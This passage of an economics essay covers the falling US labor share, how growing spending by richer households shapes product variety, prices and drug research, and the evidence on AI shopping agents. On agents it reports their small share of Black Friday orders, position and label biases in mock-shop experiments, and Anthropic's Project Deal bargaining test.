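Moody's top fifth starts at an annual income between $175,000 and $200,000, so it could include a couple who both teach at a university. The spending figures therefore show how much high-income households buy, but they do not separate owners of capital from well-paid employees. Economists use the labor share to make that distinction.

In the third quarter of 2026, wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total earned from production in the country, according to Commerce Department data cited in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Corporate profits rose by $206 billion that quarter, after rising by $384 billion the quarter before, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

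The labor share can fall even when pay doesn't, and it has fallen mainly because profits have grown faster. The decline also began before the AI boom. The share was 58.4% in 1970, 56.6% in 2000 and 52.2% in 2014, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), and 50.9% in 2025, according to the revised version (2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but more than half of the fall since 2000 had happened by 2014, years before ChatGPT was released.

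If the current level holds, 2026 would be the first year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. International Business Times writes that it could be the first on record, but the Bureau's series begins in 1929 with a share of 49.5%.

A different official measure of the labor share is also at a record low. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gives a higher number because the agency leaves out some sectors, such as government, and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for work. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, traces the labor share in nonfarm business from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. This measure has fallen by about 13 percentage points since 1960, while the other has fallen by about 6.

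### Why owners receive more than they spend

Much of the income that doesn't go to labor is never paid to owners of capital either, so a labor share of 49.6% doesn't mean that owners buy half of everything. DBnomics' *Table 1.11. Percentage Shares of Gross Domestic Income* (2024) includes the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment in the non-labor share. Taxes on sales and property take another part, and companies keep some of their profits to invest.

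Suppose an economy has an income of 100 and workers receive 50. Of the other 50, 20 goes to replacing old equipment and paying taxes on production, and firms keep 10. That leaves 20 for households that own shares, bonds or buildings. These owners tend to be well off and can afford to save. If they spend 60% of their 20, or 12, and workers spend 90% of their pay, or 45, capital income pays for only 21% of consumption, even though it was half of all income before the deductions. These numbers are invented, and taxes on wages would change them, but the same deductions apply in any real economy.

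Workers and owners of capital also overlap, since many workers own some capital and the labor share includes chief executives' salaries. A falling labor share therefore shifts less spending toward the rich than it would if the two groups were separate.

The spending of rich households depends more on the stock market and less on jobs than other households' spending does. Hoham and Yang simulated the US economy twice, with household finances as they were in 1998 and as they were in 2022. In the 2022 version, which is more unequal, a bad year for the stock market reduces total consumption more, and a rise in unemployment reduces it less. The differences are small, so firms in such an economy have only slightly more reason to watch share prices and slightly less to watch the job market.

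Money that owners do not spend on themselves can still influence production. Saving finances investment in machines, warehouses and data centers, which are part of derived demand. Shares of consumer spending leave out this influence.

### Visits, advice and orders

Reports on AI shopping use three different measures. An *AI-referred visit* is a shopper's click from an AI assistant to a store. An *AI-influenced sale* is any purchase in which AI played a part, such as by comparing two televisions. An *agent-placed order* is a purchase that an agent completes itself, including payment. People who want to show that AI has taken over shopping usually cite referred visits or influenced sales.

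AI assistants send retailers little of their web traffic, but these referrals are growing fast. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that puts AI assistants' share of retailers' web traffic at less than 1%. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) cites early holiday data from the software company Adobe, in which AI referrals to retail sites rose by more than 150% in a year.

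AI helps shoppers choose much more often than it buys for them. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping, and *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) found that over half did use it to help them choose. The effect on what they bought is harder to measure. The consulting firm Kearney credits Amazon's shopping assistant with $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's business, but some of those customers might have bought the same things without it. Walmart says that people who use its assistant spend 35% more per order, which could be because the assistant persuades them to buy more or because people only ask for help with big purchases.

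AI users also seem to have more money to spend. *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) describes a survey by the payments publication PYMNTS in which shoppers who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average. If the first shoppers to rely on AI spend more than others, the share of spending that involves AI will exceed the share of shoppers who use it.

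### What agents bought on Black Friday

AI agents placed few orders themselves. Between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, Stripe recorded about $20 million in such orders, according to New York Times figures cited in Landymore (2026), *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Over the same weekend a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. The agents' share was about 0.05%, or a little less if Stripe's total has grown since.

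Manic's figure is one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. Agents' share of orders would probably be smaller than their share of dollars, because their orders tend to be large. By either measure, almost no buyers let an agent complete the purchase.

Agents' spending through Stripe has grown quickly from a small base. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that it reached 115 times its September 1 level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion. These figures suggest that agents were spending only tens of thousands of dollars a day on September 1. Travel made up more than 40% of their spending in early and mid-November, and retail made up 63% on Black Friday. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) adds that a few purchases that day exceeded $10,000 and that one in three people using an agent was doing so for the first time.

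Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, publishes the most detailed breakdown. Its *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders during the week of Black Friday as in the 2025 holiday season. The average agent order was $218, compared with $98 when people bought directly. Meta's agent Muse, introduced only in September, placed 53% of agents' orders in the last week of November, ahead of xAI's Grok with 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT with 18%. These figures cover only merchants that use Forter, so the ranking might differ elsewhere. Forter also doesn't give the number of orders behind its multiples and percentages.

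Part of the difference in order size probably comes from what people use agents for. Over three months, agents' travel orders on Forter's network averaged $509, and their food delivery orders averaged $119. People may hand over flight booking more readily than the weekly groceries because it is tedious.

Agents' share of payments at Stripe would have to grow another hundredfold to reach 5%, and a thousandfold to reach half. The earlier hundredfold increase took three months, but it started from close to nothing, and Muse's launch and the busiest shopping weekend of the year helped. The current share is good evidence that agents do not dominate purchasing now, but it is of very little use for predicting their share in 2030.

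### How an agent checks out

An agent can buy in two ways. Muse, Grok and some others use the store's web pages as a person would, adding items to the cart, filling in the address and paying. ChatGPT and Google's agent use a *commerce protocol*, a shared format through which a store's computers pass the checkout directly to the agent. OpenAI's version is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and Google's is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). A protocol works only at stores that support it, while an agent that uses web pages can in principle shop anywhere that does not block it as a bot. On Forter's network, the share of agents' orders that went through store pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% in late November.

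### Who lets an agent pay?

Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Some caution is reasonable, since agents that Visa tested in the fall often picked unsuitable products.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, though, because if nearly a quarter of adults would trust AI with a transaction, far more people are willing to use an agent than do. Some probably haven't had time to try. Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, told the New York Times that this is "a three-month-old technology" and that people who use it seem to come back. In the same article, Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth disappointing. Others may never want to use agents for most purchases because they like shopping. It isn't yet clear from Stripe's figures how many people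 fall into each group, because 41% of the weekend's agent users were new, and some of them may have been trying it once out of curiosity.

People can also leave part of a decision to AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT for three good televisions and then orders one of them has let it rule out hundreds of others. Counting only the orders that agents place therefore understates how much choosing AI already does, while counting all AI-influenced sales overstates it, because that includes people who only asked what size of screen would fit their living room. The true share is somewhere between 0.05% and half of shoppers, and the range is this wide mainly because so little has been measured.

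### Automatic ordering by businesses

These figures cover only consumers. Businesses handed routine ordering to software decades ago. A supermarket's stock system, for example, can reorder cottage cheese when the number of tubs falls below a set level, without an employee reviewing the order. Such orders are derived demand, so they do not belong in the consumer totals.

They also involve less delegation than the word "automatic" suggests. In the simplest systems, an employee has already chosen the product, the supplier and the stock level that triggers a reorder, so the software only decides when to order. A shopping agent told to find something high in protein has to choose the product itself, such as cottage cheese.

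## How does the range of products change when richer buyers gain weight?

Between 2004 and 2015, prices rose by about 14% for the groceries and household goods that the richest fifth of Americans bought, and by about 23% for those that the poorest fifth bought. A likely reason is that firms introduced more new products for richer shoppers, whose total spending was growing faster, and that these competed with existing products. The range of medicines, radio stations and neighborhood services also tends to follow how much their users spend or how many users there are, although the effects vary in size and richer people don't always gain.

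### Slower inflation for richer shoppers

*The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2018) used barcode scans from about 50,000 households to measure how fast prices rose for the products each income group bought. For products on sale in two consecutive years, prices rose by an average of 1.21% a year for the top fifth of households by income and 1.87% for the bottom fifth.

Comparing the price of the same barcode in two years misses the benefit of having new things to choose from. New products made up about 10% of the top fifth's spending and 8% of the bottom fifth's. To turn that into a price difference, Jaravel has to assume how readily shoppers switch between similar products, because a new yogurt is worth little to someone who finds it much like the old ones. With his preferred estimates, the gap widens to 0.88 points. Every income group gained from the extra variety, but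 the richest gained most.

Scanned goods make up only 7% to 13% of household spending. To cover the rest, Jaravel matched spending surveys to official price data in 256 categories, and the gap across the full basket was only 0.37 points a year. That figure may be too low, because much of the difference arises between cheap and expensive versions of the same thing, and a category that puts all cheese together hides it. When he merged the 256 categories into 22, about 80% of the gap disappeared.

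### From demand to new products to prices

Product types whose sales grew faster also had more new products and lower inflation. This alone doesn't show that demand was the cause, since people also buy more of something when it gets better or cheaper.

Jaravel therefore looked for changes in demand that were not caused by changes in the products. He sorted Americans into 7,326 groups by age, education, race, state and whether they had children. Each group has its own shopping habits, and some groups grew faster than others. If retired people buy a lot of prune juice and their number rises, demand for prune juice will rise even if nobody improves it. Jaravel assumed that each group kept the shopping habits it had between 2004 and 2006, and calculated how much demand for each type of product would have grown from population changes alone.

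Where demand grew one percentage point a year faster for this reason, inflation was 0.42 points lower for existing products and 0.62 points lower with new products included.

Age could distort this result, because the number of older people grew fastest and they may be more loyal to familiar brands, which would affect how firms develop products for them. The effect remained when Jaravel used only differences in growth within age groups. Under other controls it shrank to as little as 0.23 points for existing products, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

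The test concerns growing demand in general, and most of the groups are not defined by wealth. To connect it to inequality, Jaravel calculated how much actual income changes had shifted demand toward products richer people buy, then applied his estimate to that shift. This predicts a gap of 0.34 points a year for existing products, about half of the 0.66 he observed, so something else must account for the rest.

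When demand grows steadily for years, it leads to lower prices because it attracts new firms, and established firms can no longer charge as much above cost. The cottage cheese boom raised prices in Canada, but it was sudden. In data from 250 stores of one grocery chain, Jaravel found that changes in the store's own markup accounted for 58% of the link between customers' income and price growth. Using manufacturers' market shares, he separately estimated that falling markups explain between about half and all of the effect of demand on prices, depending on the kind of competition he assumed.

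Sales of organic food grew by 11.2% a year between 2004 and 2015, four times as fast as food sales overall, and richer households drove much of the growth. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. Equitable Growth's *Inflation inequality in the United States is due to imbalanced product innovation* (2019) lists branded drugs and craft drinks among the other products that mostly richer people buy and whose prices rose more slowly.

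Cheaper organic food even cost some poor households money. It held down the official index of food prices, which the government uses to adjust food stamps, so the benefit rose more slowly. Most people who receive food stamps don't buy organic food, so they didn't save from the lower prices.

### Medicines for people who can pay

Being neglected by companies can be worse for patients than for food shoppers, because patients may find no treatment at all. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn studied US drug approvals with a method much like the one Jaravel later adopted. As the baby boomers aged, the market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take. When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, drug companies introduced about 4% more new nongeneric drugs of that type, and 4% to 6% more drugs with an active ingredient new to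 the United States.

These numbers are less dramatic than they look. The "potential market" measures only the number of people of each age and their incomes. Actual spending on the drugs rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual spending.

Acemoglu and Linn also set out a model in which research stops altogether if the market is too small. New drugs for a disease arrive each year at the rate

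n = max(δπ − r, 0)

Here π is the yearly profit from the best available drug, δ is the number of discoveries per dollar of research, and r is the interest rate. Profit is a fixed share of the patients' combined income. If δπ is below r, a company would earn more by putting its money in the bank.

Suppose a discovery costs a billion dollars of research on average, the interest rate is 5%, and a drug company can earn 5% of its patients' combined income. The company then needs a profit of more than $50 million a year. It can earn $100 million a year from a disease that affects 50,000 people with incomes of $40,000 each, and a new drug for that disease arrives about every twenty years. Another disease affects a million people with incomes of $500 each. It has twenty times as many patients, but their combined income is only a quarter as large, so a company could earn just $25 million a year and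 none looks for a drug.

Actual drug development looks much like this. In *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases* (2002), Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues counted 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients that companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999, of which only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. In *The Drug and Vaccine Landscape for Neglected Diseases* (2013), Pedrique and colleagues used a slightly different list of diseases and found 4 out of 336 for 2000 to 2011. The share was about 1% in both periods.

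The counts alone don't show how much of this is due to money, because some of these diseases may also be scientifically harder to treat. But companies do respond when someone else pays. Acemoglu and Linn cite Amy Finkelstein's research on three US policies that made vaccines against certain diseases more profitable, for instance by having Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, cover flu shots. Companies then started more clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases. Proposals for donors to promise in advance to buy vaccines for poor countries rely on the same reasoning.

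Later research suggests a weaker link between spending and new drugs. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues estimated how much patients, insurers and governments would spend on each class of disease during a patent's lifetime. They found that a 1% larger market brought only about 0.25% more new drugs. At that rate, doubling the market would increase the number of new drugs by about 19%, whereas Acemoglu and Linn's proportional rule would double it.

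Market size may not affect the earlier stages of research. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Medicare began to cover prescription drugs. Demand may affect which discoveries companies turn into products more than it affects what scientists discover. If so, patients with little money can benefit from research that nobody did for their sake, but they still need a company to develop the drug.

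### Neighbors who like the same things

Drugs can be shipped anywhere, but a radio station or a restaurant needs enough customers nearby. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, studied 246 US radio markets, where black and white Americans tended to listen to different stations. Cities with more black residents had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of their black residents listened to the radio. Having more white residents did not benefit black listeners and may even have reduced the number of stations aimed at them. Waldfogel found the same pattern between Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners and between old and young listeners.

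He calls these effects *preference externalities*. People who share your tastes help you by making it worthwhile for someone to serve you both. He uses an example about fruit to show how other people can harm you. Suppose a fruit shop needs ten customers to survive and sells either apples or bananas. Five people in town eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples. An apple shop can survive by serving all ten. Then five people move in who eat only bananas. A banana shop opens and attracts both the newcomers and the five who had been settling for apples. The apple shop is left with five customers and closes.

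The apple eaters have lost their shop, although they are as numerous and as rich as before, because they depended on customers who bought apples but would have preferred something else. The same could happen to people with low incomes who buy the same cheap product as the middle class. If the middle-class buyers get a raise and switch to something nicer, the cheap product may have too few buyers left to cover its fixed cost, as in the earlier example.

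Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated the welfare weights that would make the existing mix of radio stations the best one. A white listener's well-being would have to count two to three times as much as a black listener's, and a non-Hispanic listener's one and a half to two times as much as a Hispanic listener's. These weights differ from Negishi's, which depend on each person's budget. Listening to the radio is free, and a group can have a low weight because it is small, because advertisers pay less to reach it, or both. People can therefore lose influence over which products are offered without losing income.

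Restaurants need far fewer customers than radio stations do, and the United States has about one restaurant for every 600 people. Even so, Waldfogel (2006), in *The Median Voter and the Median Consumer*, found that the mix of chain restaurants in nearly 15,000 zip codes depended on residents' race and education. Most chains were scarcer in areas with more black, Hispanic or less educated residents, but the chains those groups preferred were more common there.

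Some of the link between residents and local restaurants may arise because people choose to live near restaurants they like. Waldfogel thinks the long history of forced segregation makes this less of a problem when comparing black and white neighborhoods. In either case, living near others with similar tastes gives some protection to people with little money. A thousand low-income households in one district may support a cheap restaurant that they couldn't support if they were scattered across a rich city. Online shops give buyers of books and clothes the same protection by drawing customers from the whole country, but they can't do much for someone who needs a nursery nearby.

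### Tourists and nurseries in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's nurseries had to compete for space with businesses serving tourists. Overnight stays in the city rose from 8 million in 2008 to nearly 16 million in 2017, and more than 25,000 homes and rooms appeared on Airbnb. *Location Sorting and Endogenous Amenities* (Almagro and Domínguez-Iino, 2025) reports that businesses catering to tourists, such as travel agencies and cultural attractions, multiplied in nearly every neighborhood between 2011 and 2017. The number of nurseries fell in 58% of neighborhoods, with a median decline of 32%.

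In their model, the number of businesses of each kind depends on how much every group of customers spends on that kind, relative to the fixed cost of running one. For example, parents in a neighborhood might spend a million euros a year on nurseries, which keep a quarter of that after paying all their costs except rent. If each nursery's rent is 50,000 euros a year, the neighborhood can support five. If souvenir shops and restaurants then bid up commercial rents to 62,500 euros, it can support only four, even though parents spend as much as before.

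The decline probably had other causes too. Households with children became a smaller share of the population in most neighborhoods, which may have reduced demand for nurseries. Almagro and Domínguez-Iino use residents' moves between districts to estimate how much each group values different businesses. Families would accept a rent increase of about 0.14% in exchange for 1% more nurseries, compared with 0.02% for single people.

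With these estimates they simulated Amsterdam with and without short-term rentals. If shops and services had stayed the same, every group would have lost the equivalent of 1% to 2% of its income, because tourists pushed up the cost of housing. When businesses also adapted to the tourists, older families lost about 4%. Single people and younger families gained 1% to 2%, because they liked the changes in local businesses enough to make up for the higher rent.

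Older families were the richest of the three groups. They lost most because their tastes were furthest from the tourists', and having more money than their neighbors didn't protect them from an even larger amount of money coming from outside. Poorer residents can gain in the same way when new spending happens to support things they enjoy. (The comparison leaves out people in social and student housing, many of whom have the least to spend.)

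Different tastes can also help poorer residents directly. In another simulation, Almagro and Domínguez-Iino gave everyone the same preferences for local businesses, and inequality in well-being rose. With identical tastes, rich and poor compete for the same streets, and the rich can outbid the poor. When tastes differ, each group can have its own neighborhood with the businesses it likes.

### The disappearance of cheap new cars

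Carmakers have been withdrawing their cheapest models from the US market. Mitsubishi stopped selling the Mirage there, and Nissan dropped the Versa, which had been the country's cheapest new car. In September 2025 the average price Americans paid for a new car passed $50,000 for the first time, according to the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book.

This is roughly what we would expect if richer households were doing more of the buying. A factory can often build either a small sedan or a more profitable SUV, and it makes sense to build the SUV if enough people can afford it.

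But there are several other explanations. Both cars were imports, the Mirage from Thailand and the Versa from Mexico, and in 2025 the United States put a 25% tariff on many foreign cars. Americans at most income levels have come to prefer larger vehicles. Cars also last longer than they used to, so a careful buyer with $18,000 may choose a three-year-old Toyota over a new Versa. And the average price would rise even if carmakers changed nothing, because people with less money stopped buying new cars.

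In 2025 BYD was selling a small electric hatchback in China for less than $10,000, while a 100% US tariff on Chinese electric cars kept it off the American market. Carmakers evidently can build a cheap car and can have reason to sell one. I therefore think trade policy and the used-car market explain at least as much of the disappearance of cheap new cars as the growing spending of the rich does.

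### When luxuries become cheap

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that capitalism's achievement was making silk stockings affordable for factory workers, rather than "providing more silk stockings for queens". On this view, rich buyers do everyone else a service by paying for the early, expensive version of a product. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost about $4,000 when it went on sale in the 1980s. There are now more mobile subscriptions in the world than people, and a cheap smartphone can do far more than that phone could. This required no transfer of income to the poor, because firms found that they could earn more from billions of customers than from a few thousand executives.

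Discount shops are further evidence that selling to people with modest incomes can be good business. Walmart and Aldi became two of the world's largest retailers by doing so. Hausman and Leibtag (2007), in *Consumer Benefits from Increased Competition in Shopping Outlets*, found that shoppers gained a good deal when large discount stores began selling groceries in the United States, and that low-income households gained most. Households outside the top tenth still do most of the country's consumer spending, so a large company has good reason to want their business.

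Jaravel accepts that luxuries can become cheap but doubts that this happens much with packaged goods. He found that the difference in new products is mainly between types of product, and rich people merely buying new items first would not produce this pattern. He adds that cars and electronics may be different. Discount retail doesn't remove the gap in inflation between low-income and richer families, because much of it arises within the same chains and even the same stores. A low-income family may pay less by shopping at Walmart, but the prices of what it buys there may still rise faster than the prices of what a richer family buys.

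Mass production can spread its gains unevenly, even in electronics. Jaravel cites Alon Eizenberg's finding that rapid improvements in computer processors mostly benefited the fifth of buyers who cared least about price. He also cites Benjamin Faber and Thibault Fally, who found that the most productive firms tend to target wealthier households. Some large companies make their money from mass markets, but large, efficient firms don't always target them.

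Rich shoppers' demand for organic spinach attracted competition, which lowered the price, and poorer shoppers can now buy it at a 7% premium. But this helps only those who want organic spinach. If low-income households had switched to such products in large numbers, they would have shared in the lower inflation, and the gap that Jaravel measured would have been smaller.

Luxuries are most likely to spread when rich and poor want much the same thing and most of the cost is in designing it or learning to make it. Once a phone company has paid for a design, it can sell another phone for little more than the cost of parts and assembly. Purchases by the rich help the poor much less when the poor don't need the product. A drug for a disease of rich countries may one day be cheap everywhere, but it won't cure a disease of poor countries such as sleeping sickness. These purchases also help less when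 the product takes a lot of somebody's time or a piece of scarce land. A private chef, for example, costs almost as much for the hundredth family as for the first.

### How far do these results extend?

Jaravel's results depend on how fast demand grows, and the amount of demand seems to matter much less. He compared US states that began with many of a product's typical buyers with states where the number of such buyers grew. Prices rose more slowly and variety increased where demand was growing, but neither happened to any noticeable extent where demand was only large to begin with. The likely reason is that new firms enter a growing market until there is no extra profit left to attract more.

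If the rich's share of spending rose and then levelled off, inflation for rich and poor should eventually become similar again. Richer shoppers would keep their advantage, because their products would already have become relatively cheaper and more varied. The effect on products for workers would also depend on how the share rose. If owners became richer while workers' pay kept growing slowly, firms would still have some reason to develop products for workers, though less than for owners. If workers' pay fell, the market for those products would shrink.

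The grocery data contain little evidence about shrinking markets. Jaravel used population changes to predict average demand growth of 1.3% a year, and the prediction for one product typically differed from that average by only about half a percentage point. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, owners' share of income rose from 40% to 70%, which cut spending on the basic good by 32% and raised spending on the premium good by 41%. If that took ten years, demand growth for the two goods would differ by about seven percentage points a year. Jaravel's estimate would then imply an inflation gap between them of about three points a year, but this figure is too unreliable to take seriously because it applies the estimate to a difference more than ten times as large as the typical one in his data.

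The true gap could be smaller. At least half of the effect comes from falling markups, and a firm can't keep cutting its markup once it sells close to cost. After that, premium products would become cheaper only if firms cut the cost of making them.

The effect could also be larger, because a product can lose customers for years with little visible change and then disappear. A nursery that can no longer pay its rent closes, and a drug company that expects too little profit does no research, as in Acemoglu and Linn's model. To avoid this, sellers of cheap goods could raise prices a little, offer fewer varieties, or share a factory with a premium brand, and shoppers could pool their demand online. These methods would probably work for most food and clothing, where the knowledge and equipment already exist and many people want nearly the same thing. They would work less well for a new medicine,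 because a company has to pay for the research years before it can sell the first dose.

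## Do AI shopping agents choose what their users would choose?

AI shopping agents usually choose well when one product is clearly best, but in experiments they have made some strange choices when weighing one advantage against another. With two models from 2025, a seller could roughly double a product's price without losing sales if the product moved up one row on the page. In a 2026 test, position affected the final choice mainly when a model did little reasoning. Most of these experiments had no real users, so they don't show whether people would have chosen differently.

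### From a wish to a purchase

Suppose a packer at the dairy asks an agent for "something high in protein for the week" without mentioning that they dislike lumpy food and eat lunch at work.

A shopping agent has to fill in what its user's instruction leaves out, by asking, checking past orders or guessing. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) argues for studying the questions that agents ask as well as the answers they give. If an agent buying cottage cheese asks about the user's budget but not about texture, it may well order the cheapest.

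An agent that relies on a user's past behavior can choose wrongly even when it understands the user's tastes. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent judged its user's taste very well but bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had one.

The agent then searches for products. It can choose only from those it finds, and its information about them may be out of date. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, complained in late 2025 that agents often showed the wrong prices and delivery estimates and were poor at tailoring choices to individuals, according to Fortune (2025). He was talking about competitors' agents, which he has a reason to criticize, but wrong prices are easy to check.

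Next, the agent ranks the products it has found by deciding how much a better rating or a few more grams of protein is worth in dollars. It has to rely mostly on the information in the listings, few of which cover lumps. Finally, it picks a product and pays.

If each of the five steps (instruction, inferred preferences, search, ranking and choice) has a 90% chance of keeping the user's favorite product in the running, the user gets it only 59% of the time. A person shopping alone can go wrong in the same places, but may notice a problem in the picture, such as lumps, and decide not to buy the product.

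### A mock shop with shuffled products

The most detailed study of the last two steps is *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues. They built a mock online shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator), where an agent must buy one of eight products of the same kind, such as mousepads or toothpaste. Between sessions they shuffled the products' positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. The product was otherwise the same, so if an agent chose it more often after a change, the change must have been the cause.

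Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. All three were more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper, had better ratings or had more reviews. Their sensitivity to price was close to that of human shoppers. When a product with a small market share cost 1% more, the models were about 1.6% to 2.2% less likely to choose it.

The models differed more in how they responded to ratings and labels. The table shows how these affected a product that an agent would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time.

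| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose a product if it was marked as an ad, and much more likely to choose it if the shop recommended it. Advertisers may still benefit, because paying for an ad usually also buys a better position. The effect of ratings is harder to defend, since by these estimates GPT-4.1 would have been about equally likely to choose a $30 lamp rated 4.5 stars and an otherwise identical $50 lamp rated 4.6. Some users would pay $20 more for a tenth of a star, but probably not many.

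The models' choices also depended heavily on a product's position on the page. All three favored the top row, but within a row GPT-4.1 favored the left, Claude Sonnet 4 the center and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right, according to Columbia Business School's summary of the research. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude and GPT-4.1, but only about a 17% increase with Gemini.

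The agents' position bias persisted when they read a plain list of products instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. When the prompt also told them to prioritize price, they became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. A user's instructions can therefore change what an agent prioritizes, but may not remove a bias.

The agents often bought mostly the same few products, and some products never sold. This is partly because the experiment gave the agents no information about their users, so every session was in effect the same shopper making the same request. A person choosing from the same eight mousepads every day would also keep choosing the same one. Real users have different histories and ask for different things, which should spread purchases out, at least if they tell their agents enough.

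When Allouah and colleagues replaced an older version of Gemini with a newer one, market shares shifted in several product categories, although the listings and the request stayed the same. In a real market, a manufacturer that saw such a shift in its sales could easily mistake it for a change in consumers' tastes.

Sellers can also influence agents without changing their products. In a further experiment, a second AI model rewrote the description of one product in each category to appeal to the shopping agent, with instructions not to invent features. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites had no detectable effect, but some had a very large one, such as a mousepad description that raised the product's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1.

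A clearer description can also help buyers, so these gains aren't all manipulation. But if all eight sellers rewrote their descriptions, they couldn't all gain market share, and each would still have the expense of writing for agents.

### Tests of newer models

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are several generations old, so the exact numbers are out of date. The general patterns have lasted somewhat longer. A poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, lists Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from late 2025. It reports that models still differ in how position affects them, avoid sponsored products and favor those the shop promotes.

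The best evidence from 2026 on how a listing's position affects agents is more reassuring. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models to field data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people do, and a low rank did less to stop them from looking. Unlike people, however, they skipped the middle of the list. Position affected the final choice mostly when the models were set to low reasoning effort. Reasoning costs money, so a free agent might well be more biased by position than an expensive one.

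A bias can also matter to sellers without harming buyers. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents chose the first option in 56.3% of almost 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished the options. When two identical products cost the same, every model almost always took the first. The buyer loses nothing by this, since the products are identical, but the second seller loses nearly all its sales. (The models in that study include GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.)

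AI agents can have biases that human shoppers may not share. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models tend to favor the first options when all of them are good and later ones when all are poor, and that they sometimes prefer the middle one. Its authors know of no reports of people switching in this way between good and poor options, or preferring the middle one. Shops have spent decades learning about the mistakes that human customers make, and much of that knowledge may not apply to agents.

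Switching models still changes which products are recommended. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) records which products and services AI models recommend when each request is worded in six ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its newer GPT-6 Astra had different top recommendations in 33 of 121 categories. For a service that runs AI-written code in isolation, Sol recommended Modal all six times and Astra recommended E2B all six times. A developer who used only one of them would have had no hint that the choice was close. Some of the 33 differences may be due to ordinary variation in answers or in what the models found online, and the tracker measures recommendations rather than purchases.

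### When the other side has a better agent

When prices are negotiable, a shopping agent has to bargain as well as choose. *Project Deal* is unusual because it involved real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed 69 of its employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, gave each of them $100, and let AI agents trade on their behalf without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

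Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, although only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and in another run Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

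People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as just as fair as the Opus users did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. People probably care less about a few dollars than about whether they end up with a bike. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices, so instructions didn't make up for a weaker model either.

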